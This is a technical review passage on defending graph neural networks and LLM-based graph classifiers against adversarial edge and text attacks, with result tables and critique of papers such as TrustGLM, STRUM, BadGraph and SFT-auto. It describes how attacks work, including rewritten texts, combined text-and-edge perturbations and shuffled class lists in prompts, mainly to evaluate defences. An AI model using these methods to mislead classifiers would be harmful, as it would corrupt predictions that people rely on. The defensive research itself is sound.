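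Ma and colleagues also compared their method with RobustGCN and SimP-GCN, which adds links between nodes with similar features. SimP-GCN scored 40% to 43% on Cora under all three attacks on overall accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it scored 74.4% on Cora under DICE at the same 40% rate. This large gap suggests a configuration problem, so the comparison is weak evidence that purification is the better defence.

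### Using a purified graph with a GraphLLM

Zhang and colleagues tested their purified graphs only on GNNs, as did Ma and colleagues. Lei and colleagues tested purifiers and GraphLLMs separately, and criticise GraphEdit, LLM4RGNN and LangGSL for remaining closely tied to GNNs. The closest evidence that a cleaner graph helps a GraphLLM comes from their similarity filter for LLaGA and SFT-neighbor, but the filter can only delete edges.

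Some purified graphs must be converted before an LLM-based model can use them. GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN produce edge weights, which LLaGA's hop-averaging template could use in a weighted mean. LLaGA's neighbour tree and SFT-neighbor need a list of neighbours, so the defender has to choose a cutoff. In the example with eight papers, a cutoff of 0.5 would remove the false edge, but a cutoff of 0.1 would keep it and also make full neighbours of the papers joined by spurious weights of 0.18.

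The cost of wrongly deleting a genuine edge also depends on how the model reads the graph.

| Model | What it loses | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-enhanced GNN | One neighbour's message, and paths through that edge | Other neighbours and the node's own features |
| LLaGA, neighbour tree | Up to 11 of 111 positions | Another neighbour fills the place if the node has more than ten |
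| LLaGA, hop averaging | One vector from the first average, with effects on later ones | The target's own text has a separate vector |
| GraphPrompter | A neighbour and any nodes within three hops reachable only through it | The target's text is in the prompt |
| GraphGPT | Possible graph tokens and messages in the encoder | The target's title and abstract are in the prompt |
| SFT-neighbor | One neighbour's text | Another text replaces it if the node has more than six neighbours |

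If the defender retrains SFT-neighbor on the purified graph, this loss is at most roughly the benefit that neighbours provide on clean data. A purifier that deletes too much could therefore do serious harm on the shopping graphs, where neighbours' texts help most, but almost none on WikiCS.

Added edges could cause a different problem by displacing genuine citations. On Cora, LLM4RGNN adds about seven neighbours per paper on average, compared with four in the original graph, but SFT-neighbor accepts only six and prefers those with the most edges. The predicted neighbours would also tend to repeat what the LLM can already read in the target's own text, because LLM4RGNN selects them for their similarity to it. A GraphLLM would probably gain less from these additions than a GCN with word counts does. Retraining SFT-neighbor on LLM4RGNN's graph, once with the added edges and once with only the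 deletions, would test this.

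## Training on perturbed graphs

To train on perturbed graphs, the defender alters the training data as an attacker might, keeps the correct classes, and trains the model to predict them. This changes only the model's trained weights, whereas pruning, robust aggregation and purification change the graph or the way a model combines neighbours. The method works even for a GraphLLM with no aggregation step, and it adds no computation at prediction time.

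### Worst-case training and random noise

Adversarial training prepares a model for the most harmful change within a set limit. If *G* is the graph, *B*(*G*) the set of perturbed graphs within the limit, θ the model's weights and *L* the loss (a measure of prediction error), the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{G' \in B(G)} L(f_\theta(G'), y)$$

The inner step finds the perturbed graph on which the current model does worst, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that graph. Random noise injection replaces the maximum with an average over perturbations drawn from a distribution *q*:

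$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim q(G)}\, L(f_\theta(G'), y)$$

Suppose an attacker can add one of five false edges to a paper, and the model's losses on these edges are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 2.0. Training that lowers the first four losses to 0.1 reduces the average from 0.6 to 0.48 but leaves the worst case at 2.0. Adversarial training would first lower the loss on the fifth edge.

Finding the worst graph exactly is impractical. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers, and at a 20% perturbation rate the attacker can add or remove the link in any 1,086 of those pairs. Defenders therefore approximate the inner step, often by perturbing the nodes' vectors instead of the edges.

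With either method, the training perturbations must resemble the attack in type, size and the nodes they affect. Training on false edges, for example, may not protect a model against false texts.

### GRAND and NoisyGCN

GRAND, from 2020, hides the feature vectors of randomly chosen nodes during training. With $\tilde{X}$ as the remaining features and $\hat{A}$ as the scaled adjacency matrix, it computes

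$$\bar{X} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} \hat{A}^k \tilde{X}$$

and classifies each node from the result. It repeats this with several random selections and penalises the model if its predictions differ between them, so the model cannot depend heavily on any single neighbour. Lei and colleagues hid half the nodes each time, drew four selections and set *K* to 2 or 4.

NoisyGCN (2024) is an ordinary GCN trained with random noise added to the features. Neither method trains on false edges. The table shows accuracy (%) with RoBERTa features on clean data and under the 20% structural evasion attack from the earlier sections.

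| Dataset | Plain GCN, clean / attacked | NoisyGCN, clean / attacked | GRAND, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.8 / 73.3 | 88.0 / 73.6 | 88.8 / 79.9 |
| PubMed | 88.8 / 82.9 | 88.8 / 83.0 | 90.5 / 86.4 |
| WikiCS | 84.9 / 31.5 | 84.4 / 32.1 | 85.9 / 71.9 |
| Photo | 86.5 / 57.4 | 86.4 / 57.8 | 85.5 / 69.5 |
| Computer | 89.2 / 55.1 | 89.2 / 55.1 | 88.1 / 64.9 |
| Reddit | 67.8 / 65.2 | 67.8 / 65.8 | 65.8 / 63.4 |

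NoisyGCN gave almost no protection. The small random changes it makes to every vector do not closely resemble the effect of a false edge, which pulls a node's neighbourhood average towards a specific wrong class.

GRAND was much more accurate than the plain GCN under attack, except on Reddit. It was less robust than RUNG on Cora and WikiCS but is a good choice for the two shopping graphs, where pruning removed many useful edges. On Photo, Guardual scored 4.2 points higher than GRAND under attack and 5.8 points lower on clean data, so GRAND is more accurate on average unless more than about 58% of inputs are attacked. On Computer, the threshold is about 63%.

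Some of GRAND's advantage may come from its averaging rule, which gives the node's own text a separate term, rather than from the random hiding. Training GRAND without the hiding would separate the two effects. The protection did not extend to evasion attacks on texts. When Lei and colleagues rewrote 40% of the test texts on Cora, GRAND scored 69.4% and the plain GCN scored 81.1%.

### Random noise in GraphLLMs

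Lei and colleagues adapted noise injection to LLaGA, GraphGPT and SFT-neighbor. They made three versions, which injected false edges, false texts or both at a rate of 10%. For LLaGA and GraphGPT, they altered the whole graph before training. For SFT-neighbor, they altered individual training prompts, either by adding unconnected nodes as neighbours or by replacing a node's text with one from another class.

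LLaGA has results for all three versions on eight datasets. On average, its accuracy changed by the following numbers of percentage points compared with ordinary training:

| Training noise | Clean data | Structural evasion attack | Text evasion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| False edges | −0.1 | +2.8 | −3.8 |
| False texts | −2.2 | −5.4 | +1.7 |
| Both | −0.8 | −1.3 | +0.6 |

On all eight datasets, training with false edges raised LLaGA's accuracy under the structural attack and lowered it under the text attack. The effects were largest on Photo and WikiCS. On WikiCS, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 75.0% under the structural attack and fell from 61.1% to 51.3% under the text attack. Training with false texts had roughly the opposite effect, though it helped against text attacks on only five of the eight datasets. No dataset showed improvement under both attacks when LLaGA was trained with both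 false edges and false texts.

A likely explanation is that a model trained with false edges learns to rely on the target's text, while one trained with false texts learns to rely on the neighbours. Training with both doesn't explicitly show the model which source is reliable for a particular node. SFT-auto, a later design by Lei and colleagues, addresses this by including replaced texts, labelled as attacked, in its training data.

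Adding false edges during training protects LLaGA less than the similarity filter does on most graphs, but it hardly affects clean accuracy. On Photo, the version trained with false edges scored 86.6% on clean data and 71.9% under the structural attack, while the filtered version scored 79.5% and 76.3%. On Reddit, the version trained with false edges did better under attack, scoring 73.7% compared with 55.2% for the filtered version.

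The same noise did not help SFT-neighbor. Training with false edges lowered its accuracy under the structural evasion attack on five of seven graphs, not counting the shopping graphs Photo and Computer and the large ogbn-arxiv. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 79.5% on Cora and from 62.3% to 54.5% on Reddit. One reason may be that Lei and colleagues added false neighbours only to nodes with many edges, although nodes with few edges are easier to attack. The false neighbours were also random, whereas the attacker chose edges to mislead a classifier.

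GraphGPT performed well when trained with false edges but not with false texts. Besides the 14-point loss on Cora described earlier, false texts lowered its clean accuracy from 74.4% to 57.4% on CiteSeer and from 82.3% to 64.6% on WikiCS. LLaGA lost between two and four points on the same graphs. GraphGPT's pre-training aligns the vectors of nodes with those of their texts, so a false text probably corrupts both this alignment and the later classification.

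If an attacker has already poisoned the training graph, the defender's noise adds to the attacker's. At a 30% poisoning rate, extra false edges still raised LLaGA's accuracy on seven of eight datasets, but by no more than 2.4 points. On several datasets, these gains are small compared with the variation between runs.

### Adversarial training of projector models

In *TrustGLM*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tried adversarial training on LLaGA and GraphPrompter. They introduce the defence as training on changed edges, but in their experiments they perturbed vectors. For LLaGA, they perturbed the embeddings entering the projector and trained only the projector. For GraphPrompter, they perturbed the GNN's input and trained the GNN and projector together.

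Their simpler method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every entry of a vector by ε in the direction that increases the loss *J*. The training objective mixes the clean and perturbed losses:

$$\tilde{J} = \alpha\, J(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J\big(\theta,\ x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J),\ y\big)$$

If the vector is (0.80, 0.20), the gradient is (0.3, −0.02) and ε is 0.01, the perturbed vector is (0.81, 0.19). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and, after each one, moves the vector back within the allowed distance. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues used ten steps and set α to 0.8, so the clean loss had four times the weight of the perturbed loss. With ten steps, each training update needs about eleven gradient computations through the LLM, compared with two for FGSM.

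They tested the models on Cora against Nettack, which changes edges around one target node at a time, and PRBCD, which uses gradients to choose edges either around one target or across the whole graph. They computed both attacks on a GCN surrogate. Accuracy (%) was:

| Attack | LLaGA, ordinary | LLaGA, FGSM | LLaGA, PGD | GraphPrompter, ordinary | GraphPrompter, FGSM | GraphPrompter, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
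| None | 87.8 | 88.8 | 88.2 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 70.7 |
| Nettack | 50.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 66.1 |
| PRBCD, single target | 62.2 | 59.2 | 62.6 | 60.5 | 65.1 | 65.7 |
| PRBCD, whole graph | 74.9 | 74.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 | 69.2 | 68.3 |

Adversarial training did not protect LLaGA. The only gain under attack was 0.4 points, and PGD training made the model 13.5 points less accurate under Nettack.

The perturbations were probably too small and too evenly spread to resemble a false edge. Suppose LLaGA's text vectors have 768 entries and length 1. Changing every entry by 0.01, the ε for FGSM on Cora, moves a vector by about 0.28, and the ε of 0.001 for PGD moves it by at most 0.03. In LLaGA's neighbour tree, a false edge can replace an empty placeholder with a complete text vector, which moves that position by 1, and can do the same to ten positions below it. Because FGSM and PGD used different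 values of ε, the results on Cora are not a fair comparison of the two.

GraphPrompter's accuracy improved under every attack, but its clean accuracy also rose, by 5.0 points with FGSM and 3.0 with PGD. With FGSM, the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under Nettack widened from 7.2 to 10.1 points, so FGSM seems to have made GraphPrompter a better classifier overall without making it less sensitive to false edges. PGD narrowed the gap to 4.6 points, which is better evidence of robustness. Even the best clean accuracy here is well below the 80.2% that Liu and colleagues reported for GraphPrompter, so the original model may have been poorly trained. A comparison with the same amount of extra training on unperturbed vectors would show how much the perturbations contributed.

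The results also varied between datasets. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues report that FGSM training improved LLaGA on PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, but both models declined significantly on ogbn-products. Other declines were minor. A defender would therefore have to test the method on their own graph before relying on it.

### Training on altered texts and prompts

Zhang, Sheng and colleagues used data augmentation to defend against text attacks. They ran TextHoaxer, which replaces words with similar ones until the model's prediction changes, on the training texts and added the successful alterations to the training data. When they attacked the retrained models with TextHoaxer, accuracy on Cora rose from 46.7% to 67.9% for LLaGA and from 41.5% to 49.8% for GraphPrompter. This recovered about half of the accuracy that LLaGA had lost to the attack and a third of GraphPrompter's loss, even though they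 used the same attack in training and testing. They don't report the retrained models' accuracy without an attack, so it is unknown whether retraining lowers it.

Training restored much more of the lost accuracy when its perturbations matched the attack almost exactly. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues attacked GraphPrompter by shuffling the list of classes in the prompt, which lowered its accuracy on a graph of Amazon computer products from 78.3% to 57.8%. Training with randomly shuffled lists raised accuracy under attack to 76.3%, but lowered accuracy with the original order to 74.2%. There are far fewer ways to reorder a short list than to rewrite a text or rewire a graph, so random training examples represent this attack well.

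### STRUM and federated learning

*Towards Robust Text-Attributed Federated Graph Learning* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2026) introduces STRUM, a defence that combines training against edge and text attacks. In federated learning, several organisations (clients) train copies of a model on their own private data and send the trained parameters to a server, which merges them. Hospitals could train a shared model this way without pooling patient records.

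Each client trains against the most harmful perturbation $\xi_k$ of its nodes' vectors within a distance ε:

$$\xi_k^* = \arg\max_{\lVert \xi_k \rVert_2 \leq \epsilon} L\big(g_k(A_k, X_k + \xi_k),\ y_k\big)$$

Here $g_k$ is client *k*'s graph encoder, $A_k$ its adjacency matrix and $X_k$ its node features. The client also trains on texts in which STRUM has replaced words with synonyms chosen to change the prediction as much as possible. It then measures how similar the model's predictions are before and after perturbation, using the average cosine similarity $\gamma_k$. The server merges the clients' parameters $W_k$ with weights based on these scores:

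$$W_{\text{global}} = \sum_k \omega_k W_k, \qquad \omega_k = \frac{\gamma_k}{\sum_j \gamma_j}$$

Shi and colleagues call this step robustness-aware aggregation. It merges models from different clients, so it has no effect with a single client. Unlike the soft median and RUNG, it does not change how a model combines a node's neighbours.

The merging rule is also fairly weak. If four clients score 0.9 and one scores 0.4, the low scorer still gets 10% of the weight, compared with 20% in a plain average. Since the score measures consistency and not accuracy, a model that gives every node the same prediction would score a perfect 1. A malicious client could also report a false score unless the server could check it.

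Shi and colleagues tested STRUM with five clients against their own attack, GTAE, which changes a node's edges and then substitutes words in its text. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | LLaGA: no attack | LLaGA: GTAE | LLaGA: GTAE with STRUM | GraphPrompter: no attack | GraphPrompter: GTAE | GraphPrompter: GTAE with STRUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.8 | 57.3 | 81.5 | 65.7 | 51.9 | 61.5 |
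| PubMed | 86.2 | 48.6 | 84.5 | 91.3 | 67.5 | 89.1 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 62.6 | 41.7 | 60.2 | 61.2 | 39.4 | 60.2 |
| Amazon Computers | 70.8 | 50.4 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 53.8 | 67.2 |
| Amazon Sports | 80.3 | 64.9 | 78.5 | 72.0 | 51.9 | 67.8 |

The paper's discussion gives 93.1% for LLaGA with STRUM on PubMed, but both the main results and the ablation list 84.5%. It also gives 81.8% for GraphPrompter on Amazon Sports, but the main results list 67.8%.

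STRUM recovered most of the lost accuracy, and training on altered texts contributed more than training on perturbed vectors. For LLaGA on Cora, training on perturbed vectors alone raised accuracy under attack from 57.3% to 67.9%, training on altered texts alone raised it to 74.3%, and combining the two raised it to 81.5%. Shi and colleagues did not test the merging rule separately, so the improvement may come entirely from the clients' training.

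This does not necessarily contradict the finding that LLaGA could not learn to resist both kinds of attack from combined noise, because the text attacks were very different. GTAE substitutes similar words, which leaves most of a text's meaning intact, and STRUM trains on substitutions of the same kind. The attack by Lei and colleagues rewrote whole texts, so the correct class could be inferred only from the neighbours. Testing STRUM against rewritten texts would show whether its protection extends beyond the kind of attack it trains on.

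## When the attacker changes the text

GNNGuard, RUNG and several graph purifiers use the nodes' texts to decide which edges to trust. This method fails if the attacker changes the texts, because a node with a false text no longer resembles its genuine neighbours. The defence may then delete the edges that could have corrected the error.

### How pruning removes the correcting evidence

The paper in the earlier pruning example had five neighbours, three of which passed the similarity cutoff of 0.503. Suppose an attacker leaves the paper's edges alone but rewrites its abstract to make it appear to be about databases instead of machine learning. Its similarities to the five neighbours might fall to 0.29, 0.24, 0.21, 0.18 and 0.12. GNNGuard then removes all five edges and classifies the paper from the false text alone.

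A plain mean would probably have given the right answer. If the false text indicates databases with strength 0.95 and the five neighbours average 0.2, the mean over all six is 0.325, which still favours machine learning.

Pruning helps the rewritten paper's neighbours, because the false text no longer enters their averages, but it does not protect the rewritten paper itself.

RUNG can fail in the same way if its starting network places the rewritten paper further than γ from every neighbour.

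### Defended and undefended GNNs under text evasion

Lei and colleagues measured this weakness with TextFooler, a word-substitution attack they had tuned to a GCN with MiniLM features. The table shows the accuracy (%) of models with RoBERTa features on clean and attacked data.

| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.8 / 87.4 | 87.7 / 86.8 | 83.6 / 71.4 |
| CiteSeer | 75.6 / 75.2 | 76.6 / 75.6 | 74.0 / 68.7 |
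| PubMed | 88.8 / 86.4 | 88.1 / 87.2 | 90.2 / 82.3 |
| WikiCS | 84.9 / 84.4 | 84.4 / 83.8 | 83.0 / 75.5 |
| Instagram | 66.8 / 66.1 | 67.8 / 67.1 | 64.1 / 60.6 |
| Reddit | 67.8 / 66.4 | 64.6 / 63.9 | 58.6 / 54.1 |

The attack transferred poorly to RoBERTa features, and the two undefended GNNs lost at most 2.4 points. GNNGuard lost between 3.5 and 12.2 points on the same altered texts. When the defender also used MiniLM, GNNGuard fell from 82.8% to 49.6% on Cora, while the GCN that the attack was tuned to mislead scored 57.3%. GNNGuard scored higher than the GCN only on PubMed, by about three points.

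Lei and colleagues also had an LLM completely rewrite 40% of the test texts. They report that GNNGuard and RUNG, two of the best defences against false edges, were markedly vulnerable to this attack, while GCN and GAT held up well. The next table shows clean and attacked accuracy for five GNNs with word-count features.

| Dataset | GCN | GAT | RobustGCN | APPNP | GPRGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
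| Cora | 86.0 / 82.7 | 86.2 / 82.9 | 86.2 / 84.0 | 86.2 / 80.1 | 84.0 / 74.1 |
| CiteSeer | 73.9 / 60.7 | 73.9 / 61.8 | 73.8 / 63.8 | 71.9 / 38.4 | 71.3 / 40.4 |
| PubMed | 86.8 / 82.0 | 86.7 / 83.1 | 86.9 / 82.2 | 87.0 / 67.8 | 87.8 / 73.6 |
| WikiCS | 81.9 / 78.5 | 82.4 / 71.5 | 82.9 / 74.6 | 80.5 / 50.2 | 81.2 / 54.8 |
| Photo | 84.2 / 78.7 | 84.8 / 82.1 | 84.0 / 78.4 | 83.0 / 73.5 | 81.7 / 71.3 |

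If a model misclassified every altered node and was otherwise as accurate as before, its accuracy would fall to about 60% of the clean value. On WikiCS, that would be 48.3% for APPNP, which scored 50.2%, and 49.2% for the GCN, which scored 78.5%. In the GCN, information from neighbouring nodes therefore offset most of the false texts.

APPNP and GPRGNN were among the best models under structural poisoning, but they can give a node's own text a large weight, which makes them vulnerable when an attacker falsifies that text. RobustGCN hardly helped against false edges, but under text attacks it was the most accurate of the five on Cora and CiteSeer. A defence's rank under structural attacks is therefore a poor guide to its rank under text attacks.

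### Altered training texts

Text poisoning did much less damage to GNNs, including the defended ones, than to SFT-neighbor, an LLM-based model. When Lei and colleagues replaced the texts of 80% of the training nodes in CiteSeer, SFT-neighbor's accuracy fell by 25%, compared with 5% to 10% for most GNNs.

The attack was smaller than its perturbation rate suggests, because only a tenth of the nodes were in the training set. The attacker changed 8% of all texts and none in the test set. A GNN could still use the genuine texts around each altered training node. SFT-neighbor's prompts also contained neighbours' texts, but in most of its training examples the target's own text contradicted the correct class. Fine-tuning on these examples could teach the LLM a false connection between texts and classes, which would then affect its predictions for genuine texts.

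### The trade-off between text and structure

A text attack and a structural attack can produce the same conflict between a paper's text and its neighbours. Suppose the text is about databases and all the neighbours are about machine learning. The model should follow the neighbours if the attacker rewrote the text, but it should follow the text if the attacker replaced the paper's genuine citations. A rule that always prefers one source will therefore fail against one of these attacks.

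When a node's text and neighbours conflict and the model has no other evidence, whether it should follow the text or the neighbours depends on which attack is more common. Suppose a share *q* of these nodes have false text and the rest have false neighbours. Following the neighbours is then right with probability *q*, and following the text with probability 1 − *q*. Relying more heavily on either source cannot improve accuracy against both attacks.

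Lei and colleagues found a trade-off between resisting text attacks and resisting structural attacks across model families. On WikiCS, a GCN using word counts scored 81.9% on clean data, 78.5% under the text attack and 20.4% under the structural attack. SFT-neighbor scored 87.8% on clean data, 51.5% under the text attack and 86.0% under the structural attack. GraphGPT and the GNNs designed to resist false edges showed the same pattern as SFT-neighbor, while LLaGA was closer to the GCN.

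The division is not exact. LLaGA relies on the graph, but on WikiCS it lost about 18 points under the structural attack and 24 under the text attack. LLaGA encodes the target's own text in a separate vector, so a false text reaches the LLM undiluted.

Even the choice of neighbours in SFT-neighbor's prompt involves a trade-off. Choosing them at random lowered accuracy on Cora under the structural attack but raised it from 75.7% to 78.6% under the text attack. Adding class labels to the prompt reduced accuracy on Cora under the text attack to 64.5%, and on clean Instagram data from 69.2% to 35.5%.

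The severity of each attack also depends on the dataset. On PubMed, where neighbours add little to the text, SFT-neighbor lost 0.4 points under the structural attack and 22.8 under the text attack. Lei and colleagues found that false edges did more harm on Photo and Computer, where models gain much more from neighbours. A model also needs useful neighbours to recover from a false text. When the attacker rewrote texts, APPNP lost 9.5 points on Photo and 30.3 on WikiCS.

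The number of neighbours probably matters too. The average paper in CiteSeer has 2.7 neighbours, compared with about 37 for the average article in WikiCS. Under the same text attack, the GCN lost 13.3 points on CiteSeer and 3.4 on WikiCS. When an attacker rewrites a paper with one or two citations, the model has little other evidence, even if it uses all of it.

### GCORN, a defence against changed features

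Olatunji and colleagues argue that existing GNN defences are ineffective for GraphLLMs because attackers can change both the edges and the features. They note that defences based on feature similarity need clean features to work. This is a fair criticism of GNNGuard, but not every GNN defence relies on clean features.

GCORN, from 2024, is a defence against attacks on node features. Lei and colleagues classify it as weight regularisation, which means that it restricts the GNN's trained weights. To see why this could help, take a GNN layer that computes φ(*ÂHW*), where *H* contains the node vectors, *Â* is the scaled adjacency matrix, *W* is the weight matrix and φ is a function that does not increase distances. If the attacker changes *H* by Δ*H*, the output changes by at most

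$$\lVert \Delta H' \rVert_F \leq \lVert \hat{A} \rVert_2\, \lVert \Delta H \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_2$$

With the usual scaling, $\lVert \hat{A} \rVert_2$ is at most 1. A change in the features could then grow by a factor of 2.25 over two layers if $\lVert W \rVert_2$ is 1.5 in each, but it cannot grow if $\lVert W \rVert_2$ is at most 1 in both.

Such a limit is most useful against small changes. For text vectors of length 1, a word substitution that leaves a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the original moves the vector by 0.32. A complete rewrite that leaves a similarity of 0.1 moves it by 1.34, and a change that large can still do harm even if the limit keeps it from growing.

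GCORN did poorly in Lei and colleagues' tests. With word-count features, rewriting 40% of the test texts lowered its accuracy from 83.3% to 77.3% on Cora and from 73.4% to 54.5% on CiteSeer. These are drops of 6.0 and 18.9 points, compared with 3.3 and 13.3 for the plain GCN. GCORN is therefore evidence that GNN researchers have addressed feature attacks, but it doesn't show that they have found a defence that works when the attacker replaces whole texts.

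These results do not show how GCORN would perform against the attacks of Olatunji and colleagues, which replace or reorder a few characters without visibly changing the text. Their own defence, GaLGuard, uses an LLM to correct texts altered in this way. Correction works better for such texts than for rewritten ones, which may contain nothing of the original to restore.

GCORN would also be hard to transfer to a GraphLLM. It could replace the GNN in GraphPrompter, but the target's text also goes into the prompt, so a false text would reach the LLM without passing through GCORN. In LLaGA, a defender could try restricting the projector's weights. That would limit how much a small change in a text vector alters the LLM's input, though the LLM might still amplify that change.

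### WTGIA and injected nodes

WTGIA, from 2024, is a node-injection attack. The attacker controls both the injected node's text and the false edge connecting it to the target, but a defence can still trust the target's own text.

The attack was built around word-count features. For the table, Lei and colleagues add as many edges as in their 20% structural attack. The columns show accuracy (%) with word counts and with RoBERTa features.

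| Model | Cora, words / RoBERTa | CiteSeer, words / RoBERTa | PubMed, words / RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no attack | 86.0 / 87.8 | 73.9 / 75.6 | 86.8 / 88.8 |
| GCN | 59.3 / 85.4 | 49.2 / 74.0 | 77.5 / 84.0 |
| GCORN | 53.4 / 81.7 | 47.5 / 72.5 | 61.2 / 80.9 |
| GNNGuard | 67.6 / 83.2 | 65.5 / 73.7 | 82.4 / 90.3 |
| RobustGCN | 78.9 / 85.6 | 68.3 / 74.0 | 81.6 / 82.1 |
| Soft median with diffusion | 80.9 / 83.7 | 71.8 / 74.7 | 86.3 / 91.2 |
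| RUNG | 79.5 / 84.0 | 70.3 / 73.6 | 85.7 / 91.0 |

On Cora, changing the encoder improved accuracy more than changing the aggregation rule. Replacing word counts with RoBERTa features raised the GCN's accuracy by 26.1 points, while keeping word counts and adding the soft median raised it by 21.6. Adding the soft median to the GCN with RoBERTa features lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. On CiteSeer, the encoder's effect was larger by only about two points.

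On PubMed, by contrast, the soft median added 8.8 points and RoBERTa added 6.5, and using both raised accuracy from 77.5% to 91.2%. A better encoder therefore doesn't always make robust aggregation unnecessary.

RoBERTa does better partly because WTGIA targets word counts. The attack chooses words that produce harmful counts, but the resulting text need not have a harmful meaning. Even when Lei and colleagues doubled the attack's budget, the GCN with RoBERTa features scored 85.0% on Cora, while the GCN with word counts fell to 47.9%. This shows that the attack transfers poorly between encoders, but it doesn't show that RoBERTa resists false texts in general.

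The GraphLLMs had smaller losses, although their results varied. At the 20% budget on Cora, LLaGA fell from 86.3% to 83.2%, GraphGPT from 81.1% to 75.0% and SFT-neighbor from 88.3% to 79.9%. SFT-neighbor lost more than under the structural attack, where it scored 82.4%, possibly because its prompt favours neighbours with many edges and the injected nodes have far more edges than the average Cora paper.

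### BadGraph, a combined attack on text and edges

An attacker who changes both a node's text and its edges can make the false text and false edges agree. In the pruning example, the rewritten paper no longer resembles its five real neighbours. If the attacker also links it to a database paper, the two might have a similarity of 0.66. GNNGuard would then keep the false neighbour and remove the five real ones, so the paper's text and its remaining neighbour would both support the wrong class.

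In *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested BadGraph, an attack of this kind in which an LLM chooses the changes. It allows at most two edge changes per target node. The table shows accuracy (%) on Cora before and after the attack.

| Model | TF-IDF features, clean / attacked | Sentence-BERT features, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.5 / 71.3 | 87.1 / 56.0 |
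| RobustGCN | 86.7 / 70.9 | 87.3 / 56.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 85.0 / 54.7 | 86.0 / 39.9 |
| RUNG | 86.8 / 62.4 | 85.5 / 35.1 |

The paper's discussion puts RUNG's accuracy loss at over 50%. That is correct for Sentence-BERT features, where accuracy fell by 50.3 points, or 59% of its clean value, but with TF-IDF features it fell by 24.4 points, or 28%. RUNG was less accurate than the undefended GCN with both types of features.

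Chen and colleagues attribute the result to RUNG's edge reweighting, which gives too much weight to false edges. GraphSAGE was also among the weakest models, although it had resisted Mettack well in the purification tests. It keeps a node's own vector separate from those of its neighbours, which helped in those tests but also prevents genuine neighbours from diluting a false text.

Attacking the text and edges together did more damage than the two separate attacks added together. For the GCN with Sentence-BERT features, changing only the text lowered performance by 7.0 points and changing only the edges lowered it by 9.0, but changing both lowered it by 31.1. Testing a defence against text and structural attacks separately can therefore greatly underestimate its losses when an attacker combines them.

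A better encoder protected the GCN against WTGIA but not against BadGraph. Under BadGraph's attack, the GCN was less accurate with Sentence-BERT than with TF-IDF, probably because BadGraph changes what the text is about and Sentence-BERT represents the false meaning better.

These losses are not directly comparable with those in the test that rewrote 40% of the texts, because Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on the nodes that BadGraph targeted and used only paper titles as text for Cora. A title contains much less information than a title and abstract, so changing a few words can replace most of the evidence.

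Adversarial training helped slightly. It raised the GCN's accuracy under BadGraph from 71.3% to 75.2%, recovering about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the attack, and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 points. Three other GNNs, including RobustGCN, gained between 1.6 and 3.9 points.

Reading the neighbours' texts did not protect an LLM either. DeepSeek-V3, without fine-tuning, classified Cora papers using their texts and two-hop neighbourhoods. Its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 17.0% when the attacker changed both the text and the edges, to 25.6% when only the text changed, and to 67.0% when only the edges changed.

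### SFT-auto: deciding which evidence to trust

A model could escape the trade-off by recognising which source the attacker had changed. Lei and colleagues designed SFT-auto to do this, using one fine-tuned LLM both to detect false texts and to classify nodes.

The LLM learns from three kinds of training example:

- ordinary examples, with the target's text, its neighbours' texts and the correct class
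- attacked examples, in which a text from another class replaces the target's own and the correct answer is "text_attacked"
- recovery examples, which omit the target's text, so the LLM has to predict the class from the neighbours alone.

For a dataset with |*C*| classes, the share of training nodes used for attacked examples is

$$r = \min\left(\frac{1}{|C|},\ 0.15\right)$$

On Cora, with seven classes and about 1,625 training nodes, this gives roughly 232 attacked examples and the same number of recovery examples, which together increase the training set by about 29%. On ogbn-arxiv, with 40 classes, the training set grows by 5%.

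At prediction time, SFT-auto works as follows:

1. The LLM receives the target's text and its neighbours' texts, and answers with a class or "text_attacked". The prompt tells it to choose the latter if the target's class is unclear or differs from that of most neighbours.
2. SFT-auto separately checks the edges. It marks a node as structurally attacked if at least half of its neighbours have a cosine similarity to it below 0.5.
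3. If the LLM has flagged the text, SFT-auto removes that text and asks the LLM to classify the node from its neighbours alone.
4. If only the edge check has flagged the node, SFT-auto keeps the node's text and removes dissimilar neighbours and neighbours with flagged texts.
5. If neither check has flagged the node, SFT-auto classifies it in the ordinary way, leaving out only neighbours with flagged texts.

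The order of these decisions matters in the pruning example. The rewritten paper has five dissimilar neighbours, so the edge check would flag it too. If SFT-auto acted on that result first, it would remove all the genuine neighbours, as GNNGuard did. Because the text check comes first, SFT-auto removes the false text and keeps the neighbours.

The extra computation is moderate. If a share *p* of nodes need a second prediction and one run of the LLM takes time *T*, the average time per node is about (1 + *p*)*T*. That is 40% longer than SFT-neighbor takes at *p* = 0.4, and twice as long if every node needs recovery.

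Lei and colleagues found that SFT-auto performed more consistently across structural and text attacks than the other models they tested. This is better evidence of balanced robustness than their earlier attempts to train GraphLLMs on both kinds of noise, none of which improved accuracy under both attacks. However, SFT-auto's training examples resemble the test attack, since both give a node fluent text from the wrong class. Character changes or word substitutions may leave the topic recognisable, which would make them harder to detect by comparing the node with its neighbours.

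SFT-auto still needs enough genuine neighbours. If a paper has two real neighbours and an attacker adds three from another field, the paper's genuine text differs from most of its neighbourhood. Following the prompt's rule, the LLM could flag that text as false and then predict the class from mostly false neighbours. If a paper has false text and no neighbours, the LLM has no other information for predicting its class.

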